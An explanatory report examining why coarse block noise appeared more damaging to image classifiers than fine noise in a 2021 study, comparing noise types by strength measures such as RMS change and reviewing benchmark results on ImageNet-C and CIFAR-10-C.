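# Why Coarse Noise Fools Image Classifiers More Than Fine Noise

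## Kinds of image noise and how a classifier reads an image

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "frog" or "toucan". Modern classifiers are neural networks, whose output depends on many numerical weights that are adjusted by training on labelled pictures. Image noise is random variation in the brightness or colour of pixels. Cameras produce it in poor light, transmission errors add more, and researchers add it deliberately to measure how much accuracy a classifier loses as its input gets worse. The loss depends heavily on the kind of noise. In *Beyond Lp Norms*, Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang (2021) found that what they called coarse noise patterns were far more damaging than other random noise.

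The word "coarse" covers two largely unrelated properties of noise. Noise that is coarse in amplitude changes pixels by a large amount, usually only a few of them. Noise that is coarse in space changes neighbouring pixels together, so the damage comes in blocks. Ordinary salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels black or white. It and its close relative, impulse noise, are coarse in amplitude but not in space, because they change each pixel independently of its neighbours. Yet Sehwag and colleagues grouped impulse noise with two noises that do come in blocks.

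This report distinguishes three kinds of noise. Fine noise changes every pixel independently by a small or moderate amount. Sparse extreme noise changes a few pixels by a large amount and leaves the rest unchanged. Block noise changes neighbouring pixels together, and "spatially coarse" refers only to this kind.

### Noise that treats each pixel separately

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its red, green and blue brightness. Files usually store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts them on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). A picture of 224 by 224 pixels is an array of 150,528 numbers. Here $x$ is one of these scaled numbers, $x'$ is its noisy version, and $\text{clip}$ sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

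Sehwag and colleagues generated their noises with imgaug, an open-source Python library for altering images. The exact recipes matter because some of imgaug's differ from the textbook ones.

Gaussian noise adds a random amount from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$x' = \text{clip}(x + \varepsilon), \quad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

With Gaussian noise, only about 1 change in 370 exceeds three standard deviations. Laplace noise has the same additive form, but $\varepsilon$ follows the density $\frac{1}{2b}e^{-|\varepsilon|/b}$, which has a sharper peak and longer tails. Its standard deviation is $b\sqrt{2}$, and about 1 change in 70 exceeds three standard deviations. Laplace noise therefore falls somewhere between Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise, according to imgaug's *augmenters.arithmetic* page. In uniform noise, by contrast, $\varepsilon$ is equally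 likely to fall anywhere between $-a$ and $a$, so no pixel changes by more than $a$. *ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026) uses a blended variant, $x' = (1-t)x + tu$ with $u$ uniform between 0 and 1, which lowers the picture's contrast as well as adding noise.

Poisson noise, also called shot noise, comes from the fact that light arrives in discrete photons. If a fully bright pixel collects $c$ photons on average, then

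$$x' = \text{clip}(k/c), \quad k \sim \text{Poisson}(cx)$$

Before clipping, the variance is $x/c$, so bright pixels fluctuate more than dark ones and a black pixel stays black. For a mid-grey pixel ($x = 0.5$), the standard deviation is 0.09 at $c = 60$ and 0.41 at $c = 3$. The function that imgaug calls Poisson noise instead draws every pixel's noise from the same Poisson distribution, flips the sign at random and adds the result, so black pixels change too. With a mean of 40 on the 0-to-255 scale, nearly every pixel moves up or down by about 0.16 on the 0-to-1 scale.

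All of these count as fine noise, at least at moderate settings. Salt-and-pepper noise replaces values where the additive noises shift them. With density $p$, meaning the share of pixels that the noise replaces, a pixel turns black with probability $p/2$, turns white with probability $p/2$ and otherwise keeps its value. Impulse noise, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, describe as a colour analogue of salt-and-pepper noise, applies the same rule to each colour value separately:

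$$x' = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p/2 \\ 1 & \text{with probability } p/2 \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Impulse noise produces coloured dots because it changes each colour channel separately. For example, a grey pixel that loses only its green value turns purple. In imgaug, impulse noise is the salt-and-pepper function with its per-channel option always on, and that is the only difference between them. On a greyscale image, the two are the same.

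At a 10% setting, impulse noise alters more pixels than salt-and-pepper noise, which alters 10% of them. Impulse noise replaces 10% of the colour values, and each pixel has three, so $1 - 0.9^3$, or 27%, of pixels have at least one altered value.

The imgaug source code draws the replacement values for salt-and-pepper noise from a U-shaped distribution, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which is concentrated near the two ends of the brightness scale. The dots are therefore not exactly black or white, and a third of the values fall in the middle half of the scale, between 0.25 and 0.75. This makes the library's noise somewhat milder than the formula suggests.

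Pixel dropout is the simplest of the sparse extreme noises. It sets each pixel to 0 with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Because it can only darken pixels, it has no effect on a black background and changes white areas the most.

### Noise that comes in blocks

To make coarse dropout, imgaug draws a random yes-or-no mask at low resolution, enlarges the mask to the size of the image, and sets every pixel under a "yes" to zero. A mask at half the image's height and width gives black squares of 2 by 2 pixels. On a 224-pixel image, a mask 2 to 16 cells on a side gives blocks 112 to 14 pixels on a side. The library can choose the mask's height and width separately, so the blocks may be oblong, and all the blocks in one image then tend to have the same shape.

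Small masks also make the outcome vary more from one draw to the next. A 4-by-4 mask has 16 cells, so at a density of 5% it is empty 44% of the time ($0.95^{16}$) and leaves the picture unchanged, while a single "yes" affects a sixteenth of the picture.

In imgaug, coarse salt-and-pepper noise fills rectangles with black, white and grey static, rather than painting whole blocks black or white as one would expect. The library enlarges only the mask and still draws a new value for every pixel inside the masked rectangles. The result is a hybrid in which the changed pixels are grouped in coarse blocks but their values vary from pixel to pixel. Coarse dropout is block noise in the full sense, because all the pixels in a block take the same value.

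A patch of 4 by 4 grey pixels, all at 0.5, can show how the recipes differ. The Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The salt-and-pepper noise replaces two pixels (with exact black and white, for simplicity). The coarse dropout uses a 2-by-2 mask with one "yes", in the top right cell.

| Row | Gaussian noise | Salt-and-pepper | Coarse dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47, 0.59, 0.38, 0.51 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 |
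| 2 | 0.64, 0.43, 0.52, 0.40 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0.45, 0.56, 0.32, 0.61 | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.54, 0.49, 0.63, 0.42 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

Gaussian noise changes all sixteen pixels by at most 0.18 each, and the average brightness of the patch barely changes, from 0.5 to 0.4975. Salt-and-pepper noise raises one pixel by 0.5 and lowers another by 0.5, so the average stays at 0.5. Coarse dropout lowers four adjacent pixels by 0.5 each, which reduces the average to 0.375.

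### From pixels to a category

Most classifiers in this field are convolutional networks. They process an image with filters, which are small grids of weights, often 3 by 3. The network lays a filter over one spot of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it, adds up the products, and writes the sum into a new grid. It then moves the filter along by a pixel and repeats. Training sets the weights, and many filters in the first layer come to respond to simple features such as edges or patches of colour.

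Take a filter with +1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and −1 down the right. It gives a large result where the left side is brighter than the right, in other words at a vertical edge. A 3-by-3 filter fits on the 4-by-4 patch in four positions. On the clean grey patch all four results are 0, as they should be, since a plain grey area has no edges. The noisy patches give the following, in the order top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right:

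- Gaussian noise: 0.34, 0.06, 0.16, 0.05
- salt-and-pepper: 0, 1, 0, 0.5
- coarse dropout: 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5

Each noise produced some evidence of an edge that is not there. The three settings differ in strength, so these numbers cannot be used to rank the noises.

The network then applies a simple nonlinear function to the filter's results, usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative results into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without a nonlinear step, a stack of filters would amount to one weighted sum, and extra layers would add nothing. At some points, the network then shrinks the grid by pooling. Max pooling over 2 by 2 cells keeps the largest of four neighbouring results. In the example, it passes on 0.34 for Gaussian noise and 1 for each of the other two. Average pooling passes on 0.15 for Gaussian noise, and 0.38 and 0.75 for the other two.

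The next layer applies new filters to the shrunken grids, so each of its results depends on a wider area of the original picture. Finally, the network computes a score for each category as a weighted sum of all the values in the last layer, and it picks the category with the highest score.

Cohen and Gilmore trained a baseline network on 28-by-28-pixel greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. It is small enough to trace in full. The first layer has 32 filters and the second has 64, all 3 by 3, followed by 2-by-2 max pooling. This produces 64 grids of 12 by 12, or 9,216 numbers, which the final layer uses to compute ten scores, one for each digit. The network has about 111,000 weights and uses tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, in place of ReLU. Classifiers for photographs follow the same plan with many more layers.

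A vision transformer instead starts by cutting the image into square patches, commonly 16 by 16 pixels, which makes 196 patches for a 224-pixel image. It computes each feature of a patch as a weighted sum of the patch's 768 colour values, and adds a code for the patch's position. Its later layers use attention, which updates each patch's features with a weighted mixture of the features of all the patches. Information can therefore cross the whole image in a single layer, whereas a convolutional network needs several. For noise, the first step may matter as much as attention, because each of its sums combines 768 numbers, while a 3-by-3 filter on a colour image combines 27.

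### Accuracy, adversarial perturbations and the standard test sets

Accuracy is the share of test images for which the classifier scores the correct category highest. Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish two ways of measuring accuracy on altered images. Corruption robustness is average accuracy over corruptions such as noise or fog, which don't depend on the classifier being tested. Adversarial robustness is worst-case accuracy when an attacker can make any change to the image within a small limit.

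A change found in that way, by optimization or search, is an adversarial perturbation. It can be far too faint for a person to notice. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, measure a classifier's robustness by the smallest such perturbation, averaged over many images:

$$\rho(x) = \min_{\delta} d(x, x+\delta) \quad \text{such that } x + \delta \text{ causes an error}$$

Here $x$ is the whole image, $\delta$ is the change and $d$ is some measure of distance. Finding the true minimum is close to impossible in practice, so researchers run many different attacks and keep the smallest change they find. Some of the attacks in Foolbox use only random noise (Gaussian, uniform or salt-and-pepper, independent for each pixel) and search for the lowest strength at which the classifier's answer changes. These attacks fall between the two kinds of robustness, because the noise pattern is random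 and only its strength is tuned to the classifier.

Most of the test images come from two collections of labelled pictures, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. ImageNet has 1,000 categories of photographs, which classifiers usually process at about 224 by 224 pixels. CIFAR-10 has ten categories, and its images are 32 by 32 pixels. A block 14 pixels wide covers a sixteenth of the width of an ImageNet picture but nearly half the width of a CIFAR-10 picture, so block sizes in pixels are not directly comparable between the two.

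Hendrycks and Dietterich built corrupted versions of ImageNet and CIFAR-10. ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to ImageNet's validation images, which are held back from training. The types fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts such as compression. Researchers may not train a classifier on these corruptions, so a good score reflects tolerance of unfamiliar damage. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. The three noise types, Gaussian, shot and impulse, act on every value independently, so neither benchmark contains block noise.

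The severity levels are much milder on the small, 32-pixel images. Cohen and Gilmore list the ImageNet-C settings and the range for Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C. The other settings for the small images come from a copy of the benchmark's code in yamle, a machine-learning library.

| Noise | What the setting means | ImageNet-C, levels 1 to 5 | CIFAR-10-C, levels 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | standard deviation | 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38 | from 0.04 to 0.10 |
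| Shot | photons at full brightness | 60, 25, 12, 5, 3 | 500, 250, 100, 75, 50 |
| Impulse | share of colour values replaced | 3%, 6%, 9%, 17%, 27% | 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 7% |

"Sparse" no longer describes impulse noise well at the top level of ImageNet-C, where the noise replaces 27% of the colour values and 61% of pixels have at least one wrong value. At the top level of CIFAR-10-C, about 20% of pixels do.

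## The experiment that found coarse noise most damaging

Random noise was only a small part of the 2021 study. Sehwag and colleagues wanted to know how easily an attacker could fool a classifier with changes that also occur in the physical world, such as a shifted viewpoint, blur, fog or noise, and whether a single network could learn to withstand them all. Earlier research on such attacks had mostly covered rotation, translation and colour changes. Sehwag and colleagues tested 24 transformations and presented the results at that year's IEEE Military Communications Conference.

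### How the attack worked

Eight of the transformations were geometric: translation, rotation, scaling, shearing, perspective change and three kinds of warping. Five blurred or pixelated the picture, two changed its brightness or contrast, and three simulated snow, clouds and fog. The remaining six were random noises. Gaussian, Laplace and Poisson noise are fine, impulse noise is sparse and extreme, and coarse salt-and-pepper and coarse dropout are block noises. The experiment did not include ordinary salt-and-pepper noise or pixel dropout.

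The targets were two ResNets (residual networks), convolutional networks with shortcuts that carry values past some layers. A 50-layer ResNet-50 classified the full ImageNet, and an 18-layer ResNet-18 classified a ten-category subset whose images kept the full 224 by 224 pixels. Sehwag and colleagues avoided CIFAR-10 because even mild blur or weather effects can badly distort its small pictures.

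They trained both networks only on unaltered pictures because they planned to test training on altered ones later, as a defence. This left the ResNet-50 weaker than usual. It classified 68.4% of clean test images correctly, whereas *Performance degradation of ImageNet trained models by simple image transformations* (Maheshwari, 2022) reports 76.1% for the standard ResNet-50 in the PyTorch software library.

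For each test image and each transformation, Sehwag and colleagues drew 50 random settings, made 50 altered versions and kept the most damaging one:

$$\hat{\gamma} = \underset{\gamma \in \{\gamma_1, \dots, \gamma_{50}\}}{\arg\max}\; L(\theta,\, T(\gamma, x),\, y)$$

Here $T(\gamma, x)$ is the image $x$ after transformation $T$ with setting $\gamma$, $y$ is the correct category, and $\theta$ is the network's weights. The loss $L$ grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct category. Worst-of-50 accuracy is the fraction of images for which the network classifies this worst version correctly. Single-draw accuracy is measured on one random version of each image.

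The method comes from *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017), which applied it to rotations and translations, using the worst of ten random versions. Attackers more often follow the slope of the loss, changing the input step by step to raise it. Sehwag and colleagues had little success with that approach. When they varied the settings of several transformations, including impulse noise, on a single image, the loss rose and fell so irregularly that an optimizer following the slope would easily get stuck on a minor peak.

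### What the attacks did to accuracy

Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.4% to an average of 21.4% across the 24 attacks. On the ten-category subset, the average under attack was 33.2%. Sehwag and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of categories, since a network with 1,000 categories has more possible wrong answers.

| Group | Transformations | ImageNet, worst-of-50 accuracy | Ten-category subset, worst-of-50 accuracy |
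|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 8 | 21.0% | 37.2% |
| Random noise | 6 | 14.6% | 29.7% |
| Blur | 5 | 28.8% | 46.7% |
| Brightness and contrast | 2 | 33.7% | 18.6% |
| Weather | 3 | 15.7% | 21.3% |

The study's text assigns these two columns the other way round, almost certainly by mistake. The column beginning with 21.0% averages 21.4% when weighted by the number of transformations in each group, which is exactly the overall figure for ImageNet. The same weighted average for the other column is 33.8%, close to the figure for the subset.

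Noise was the most damaging of the five groups on ImageNet. Within that group, Sehwag and colleagues write that coarse salt-and-pepper, coarse dropout and impulse noise "are far more adversarial than other random noise distributions". Coarse noise brought accuracy on ImageNet to as low as 0.1%, the same rate at which a random guess among 1,000 categories would be right. The network was not necessarily guessing, though, because an image counted as wrong if the network misclassified even one of its 50 noisy versions. A network could therefore do reasonably well on a typical noisy picture and still score close to zero.

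The group average also limits how large the gap between coarse and fine noise can have been. The six noises averaged 14.6% accuracy, so their accuracies add up to 87.6. Even if all three coarse noises had reduced accuracy to zero, the three fine noises could have averaged no more than 29.2%. On average, fine noise therefore removed at least 39 of the network's 68 points of accuracy, and coarse noise removed at most another 29. All the noises being ranked did severe damage, but accuracy may understate how much harsher the coarse ones were, because it can't fall below zero.

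Sehwag and colleagues do not explain the ranking. They add only that coarse noise remained among the most damaging transformations for networks trained against it.

### From a ranking to a cause

It is tempting to read the result as evidence that classifiers have a special weakness for coarse noise. That reading depends on an argument which Sehwag and colleagues don't make themselves:

1. The six noises were comparable in strength.
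2. The coarse noises caused more errors than the fine ones.
3. Therefore, coarseness caused the additional errors.

Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment, with the same six noises and 50 draws per image. Several later experiments are relevant to parts of the argument, and together they give reasons to doubt each step.

Sehwag and colleagues limited the settings of each transformation to avoid degrading visual quality, and listed the ranges in an appendix. This is sensible in a study of attacks, since an attack that makes the picture unrecognizable proves little. But limiting each noise separately does not make the noises equally strong. Their settings also use different units. Gaussian noise has a standard deviation, impulse noise has a share of colour values to replace, and coarse dropout has a density and a block size. Comparing them requires a common measure of strength,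 and more than one is possible.

The default settings in imgaug make coarse noise denser than impulse noise. Impulse noise replaces between 0 and 3% of the colour values. Coarse salt-and-pepper and coarse dropout mark between 2% and 10% of the cells in a mask that is 3 to 8 cells on a side, which gives blocks roughly 28 to 75 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image. The average density is 6% for the block noises, four times the 1.5% for impulse noise. The 2021 study may have used other ranges, but an experiment with these defaults would compare light impulse noise with heavy block noise.

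Because the score comes from the most damaging of 50 draws, it depends more on the maximum setting the experimenters allowed for each noise than on the average setting. If the settings are spread evenly over a range, the strongest of 50 draws lies on average 98% of the way up ($50/51$), and the most damaging version is usually one of the stronger ones.

The settings may also explain why a recent experiment on CIFAR-10 found the opposite order. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) reports that networks trained with some noise had a lower loss under sparse, extreme salt-and-pepper noise than under fine Gaussian noise. The Gaussian noise affected every pixel and had a standard deviation of 0.5, half the brightness scale, while the salt-and-pepper noise affected only 20% of pixels. The experiment compared the two at the highest level tested for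 each, not at equal strength, so it cannot show which kind is worse.

Worst-of-50 accuracy measures how well a network does on the most damaging of 50 noise draws, not on a typical one. Engstrom and colleagues found that networks did significantly better on random rotations and translations than on the worst ones. This gap may differ between types of noise. Fifty draws of Gaussian noise at one setting look much alike, but fifty draws of coarse dropout put the black blocks in different places, and some will cover the object. Coarse noise could therefore rank worst under this score without ranking worst on a single draw.

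Maheshwari used the same library with a single draw per image, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. His test is only a rough counterpart to coarse dropout, because it blanked out one rectangle instead of a random set of blocks. The standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7 points when the rectangle was half the picture's height and half its width, which is a quarter of its area. It lost 7.9 points under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1, and 23.2 points with a standard deviation of up to 0.2. The block was therefore more harmful than the milder noise and much less harmful than the stronger noise. The order was the same for a vision transformer, which lost 9.4 points to the block and 4.6 and 13.6 points to the two levels of noise. Here, too, the ranking depends on the settings, and blanking out a quarter of the picture did far less damage than the 2021 study found for coarse noise.

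**Cause.** Even if the strengths had been equal and the score had been fair, "coarseness" would not be a single cause. The word's two meanings overlap in the six noises:

| | Each pixel changes independently | Neighbouring pixels change together |
|---|---|---|
| Small or moderate changes | Gaussian, Laplace, Poisson | none |
| Large changes | impulse | coarse salt-and-pepper, coarse dropout |

Every block noise in the study also made large changes to pixels. Impulse noise has no blocks but was still among the most damaging, so blocks cannot be the whole explanation, although they may add to the damage.

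The three coarse noises also replace a pixel's original value, whereas the three fine noises add to it. A pixel shifted by Gaussian noise still carries some trace of its original brightness, while a pixel blackened by coarse dropout carries none. The 2021 ranking could therefore be due to erased information rather than coarseness.

Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, came closer to isolating the effect of blocks. They set a fixed share of each picture's pixels to zero and varied only the size of the patches they removed. Equal shares mean equal strength on average here, because every removed pixel gets the same value. Their test set consisted of 5,000 ImageNet pictures, of which a ResNet-50 classified 96.7% correctly when they were intact. With 10% of the pixels removed, its accuracy was:

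- 75.3% with patches of 16 by 16 pixels
- 44.9% with patches of 8 by 8
- 30.1% with patches of 4 by 4
- 54.4% with single pixels

Accuracy was lowest for small patches and highest for the largest ones. If spatial coarseness were harmful in itself, accuracy should have fallen steadily as the patches grew. At this density, 16-pixel patches were the least harmful size for all 16 networks that Malik and colleagues tested, and single pixels were the most harmful for ten of them.

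This is fairly strong evidence that coarser noise is not always more damaging, but it does not directly contradict the 2021 result. Malik and colleagues scored random removals, not the worst of 50, and imgaug's default blocks are considerably wider than 16 pixels.

### Dependence on the network

The 2021 result also comes from ResNets, a 2015 design, trained without the usual augmentation. Other networks are far more accurate when blocks are missing. Naseer and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, divided ImageNet pictures into 196 patches and blacked out a random half of them. A ResNet-50 scored 0.1%, the same figure that Sehwag and colleagues report for coarse noise. DeiT-S, a vision transformer of almost the same size (22 million weights against 23 million), scored 70%. So even in 2021, not all image classifiers fell to near-zero accuracy under block noise.

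Models also vary widely in how well they tolerate fine noise. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,174 pretrained models on ImageNet pictures with added Gaussian noise. One small vision transformer's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 30.5%, while that of a larger and newer one fell only from 86.7% to 77.5%. The study did not test coarse noise, so we can't tell from its results whether the gap between coarse and fine noise has narrowed.

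## What it means for two noises to be equally strong

The usual way to compare noises whose settings use different units is to measure the change that each one makes to the image. If an image consists of $N$ brightness values, and $\delta_i = x'_i - x_i$ is the change to value $i$, there are four common measures:

- L0 size: the number of pixels that change at all
- L2 size: $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, the overall Euclidean length of the change
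- L-infinity size: the largest single $|\delta_i|$
- RMS change: the L2 size divided by $\sqrt{N}$

For the same RMS change, L2 size grows with the number of values in the image. An RMS change of 0.1 gives an L2 size of 5.5 on a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 values) and 39 on an ImageNet image (150,528 values). RMS change is therefore better for comparing noise across datasets.

The measures disagree about which noise is strongest. Take a greyscale picture of 32 by 32 pixels, all at 0.5:

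| Noise | L0 | L2 | L-infinity | RMS change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, up to 0.2 either way | 1,024 | 3.7 | 0.20 | 0.115 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.1 | 1,024 | 3.2 | about 0.34 | 0.100 |
| Salt-and-pepper, 2% | 20 | 2.3 | 0.50 | 0.071 |
| Salt-and-pepper, 10% | 102 | 5.1 | 0.50 | 0.158 |
| Coarse dropout, 10% | 102 | 5.1 | 0.50 | 0.158 |

The two fine noises are the strongest in the table by L0 size and the weakest by L-infinity size. By L2 size and RMS change, they fall between salt-and-pepper noise at 2% and at 10%. Those two salt-and-pepper noises have the same L-infinity size, although the 10% noise replaces five times as many pixels.

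The last two rows are identical because none of these measures depends on where the changed pixels are. Matching two noises in strength can therefore rule out strength as the reason one fools a classifier more, but it doesn't show whether blocks matter.

A good reason to prefer RMS change for noises that act on each value separately is that the first layer of a network computes weighted sums of pixel values. If the changes are independent and average zero, they give each sum a variance of $\sum_i w_i^2$ times the squared RMS change, where the $w_i$ are the filter's weights. Two noises with the same RMS change therefore disturb the sums equally on average, whether the changes are many and small or few and large. This does not hold for block noise, because its changes are not independent.

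### The RMS change of noises that replace pixels

Since salt-and-pepper noise turns a value $x$ into 0 or 1 with probability $p/2$ each, its mean squared change, or energy, is

$$E[\delta^2] = p\left(\tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-x)^2\right) = p\left(\tfrac{1}{4} + (x - \tfrac{1}{2})^2\right)$$

On mid-grey pixels the mean squared change is $p/4$, so the RMS change is $\sqrt{p/4}$. On pure black or white pixels the mean squared change doubles to $p/2$. If brightness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the term $(x-\frac{1}{2})^2$ averages $1/12$, and the RMS change is $\sqrt{p/3}$. Most photographs should fall between the mid-grey and even cases, since they have more mid-tones than an even spread.

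The same formula holds for impulse noise, so at equal density the two have equal RMS change even though impulse noise alters far more pixels. For both kinds of dropout the energy is $px^2$, which is also $p/4$ on mid-grey and $p/3$ on an even spread of pixel values. But dropout's energy depends much more on the picture, because it is zero on a black area and $p$ on a white one.

In imgaug's milder version of salt-and-pepper noise, the replacement values have a variance of $1/8$ around 0.5, compared with $1/4$ for pure black and white. This lowers the energy to $p/8$ on a mid-grey image and $5p/24$ on an image with evenly spread brightness. With evenly spread brightness and the library's default densities, the RMS change is roughly 0.06 for impulse noise, 0.11 for coarse salt-and-pepper and 0.14 for coarse dropout. Impulse noise was among the most damaging noises in the 2021 ranking, and if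 Sehwag and colleagues used those defaults, it was about half as strong as the block noises.

Gaussian noise needs a correction for clipping. Salt-and-pepper noise never leaves the range from 0 to 1, but Gaussian noise does, and the clipping removes part of its energy. A black pixel can only get brighter, so it loses half. With evenly spread brightness, the energy that remains is approximately

$$\sigma^2\left(1 - \tfrac{4}{3}\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sigma\right) \approx \sigma^2(1 - 1.06\,\sigma)$$

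At $\sigma = 0.1$, clipping removes 11% of the noise's energy, so the RMS change is 0.095 instead of 0.1. At $\sigma = 0.38$, the top level of ImageNet-C, it removes 40%.

On a black background the two effects add up. Salt-and-pepper noise at 10% has an energy of 0.05 there, ten times the 0.005 of Gaussian noise at $\sigma = 0.1$. Pictures of handwritten digits are mostly black background, so comparing noises by their settings is especially misleading on them. Cyranka, Georges and Meyer (2019), in *Mapper Based Classifier*, avoided the problem by measuring the L2 size of the changes to each picture and plotting accuracy against that. They note that the setting and the L2 size don't correspond one to one. For example, salt-and-pepper noise at 1% replaces about eight pixels of a 28-by-28 picture. On a black background only the white replacements change anything, and there are usually between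 two and six of them, so the L2 size usually ranges from 1.4 to 2.4 at a single setting. The L2 size of Gaussian noise hardly varies between draws.

### A comparison at 10% density and a standard deviation of 0.1

In *HOLE*, Athreya and Rosen (2025) developed a way to visualize how well a network's inner layers separate its categories, and illustrated it by testing two networks on noisy CIFAR-10 images. They used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and salt-and-pepper noise with a density of 10%. The table also includes speckle noise, which is Gaussian noise multiplied by the pixel's brightness.

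| Noise | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 96.0% |
| Uniform | 76.0% | 93.0% |
| Gaussian | 63.0% | 91.5% |
| Speckle | 59.0% | 94.5% |
| Poisson | 10.0% | 89.5% |
| Salt-and-pepper | 10.0% | 62.0% |

Athreya and Rosen call the transformer's loss under salt-and-pepper noise disproportionate because the noise affected only 10% of the pixels, which is a judgement by L0 size. By RMS change, the salt-and-pepper noise was much stronger than the Gaussian noise, at 0.158 on a mid-grey image and 0.183 on an even spread of pixel values, against 0.1. It had 2.5 to 3.3 times the energy, or up to 3.7 times after clipping. Matching the two by RMS change would have required a salt-and-pepper density of 3% or 4%.

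Comparing the noises by mean absolute change reverses the order again. For salt-and-pepper noise, this is $p/2$ on any picture, because a pixel's distances to black and to white always add up to 1. (Cohen and Gilmore measured 0.085 for impulse noise at 17% on handwritten digits, which matches the formula.) At a density of 10% it is 0.05, compared with 0.08 for Gaussian noise at $\sigma = 0.1$. So anyone who judges strength by the average size of a change can still call the result disproportionate. I would not go that far, since squared changes determine the disturbance in the first layer's sums, but a deep network does not necessarily respond to RMS change alone.

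Noise strength alone could account for the ResNet-50's collapse under salt-and-pepper noise, but probably not for the vision transformer's loss. In Maheshwari's ImageNet test, doubling the maximum standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.2, which quadruples the energy, roughly tripled the losses of both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. If the same held here, the ResNet-50's loss would grow from 26.5 points to about 78, close to the 79.5 it lost to salt-and-pepper noise. The transformer's loss would grow from 4.5 points to about 13, far short of the 34 it lost. This estimate extrapolates from one dataset to another, and it becomes unreliable as accuracy nears its floor.

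The sample had only 200 images, 20 from each category. At an accuracy of 62%, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points either way. The transformer's 29.5-point gap between Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise is well beyond that, but its gap between Gaussian and uniform noise is only 1.5 points, or three images.

The ResNet scored 10.0% under both Poisson and salt-and-pepper noise. A network that gave all 200 images the same label would score exactly that, so the ResNet had probably stopped distinguishing the images. The Poisson result is odd because Poisson noise is a fine noise and lowered the transformer's score by only 6.5 points. Athreya and Rosen do not report the scale of their Poisson noise. With 255 photons at full brightness, the natural choice for 8-bit images, its RMS change on mid-grey would be only 0.044, less than half that of the Gaussian noise. Either the noise was much stronger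 than that or something else went wrong, which makes the ResNet's score under salt-and-pepper noise somewhat suspect too.

Image size is another complication. The transformer takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, seven times the width of a CIFAR-10 image. If Athreya and Rosen added the noise before enlarging the images, each noisy pixel became a patch about 7 pixels wide, so the experiment partly tested block noise.

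### Gaussian and impulse noise in the standard benchmarks

ImageNet-C offers a fairer comparison, by luck more than design. After clipping, the RMS changes at its five levels are:

| Level | Gaussian, mid-grey | Impulse, mid-grey | Gaussian, even spread | Impulse, even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
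| 4 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

Impulse noise is somewhat weaker than Gaussian noise on mid-grey pixels at the upper noise levels, and somewhat stronger when pixel values are spread evenly from black to white. The two should be close in strength on real photographs.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) tested a normally trained ResNet-50 on these noises in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. They applied the noise directly in memory, which avoids the light JPEG compression in the published ImageNet-C files. The network classified 76.2% of clean images correctly. Averaged over the five levels, it scored 44.9% under Gaussian noise, 42.9% under shot noise and 42.1% under impulse noise. The small, dense changes of Gaussian noise thus lowered accuracy by 31 points, and the large, sparse changes of impulse noise, which is similarly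 strong, lowered it by 2.8 points more. Shot noise, which is fine-grained, came within a point of impulse noise, but it is stronger than the Gaussian noise at every level on mid-grey.

This is the best evidence so far on sparse extreme noise at equal strength, and it suggests that a standard ResNet-50 is at most slightly more vulnerable to it than to other noise of the same strength. But the strengths are only approximately matched, and a modest mismatch could produce or hide a difference as small as 2.8 points.

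On CIFAR-10-C the gap looks much larger. A normally trained wide residual network, a ResNet with more filters per layer, scored 54% under impulse noise, 68% under shot noise and 70% under speckle noise in the tests by Yin and colleagues. But here the strengths do not match:

| Level | Shot, RMS change | Impulse, RMS change | Ratio of energies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 to 0.06 | 2.5 to 3.3 |
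| 2 | 0.04 | 0.07 to 0.08 | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.09 to 0.10 | 1.5 to 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.11 to 0.13 | 1.9 to 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.13 to 0.15 | 1.8 to 2.3 |

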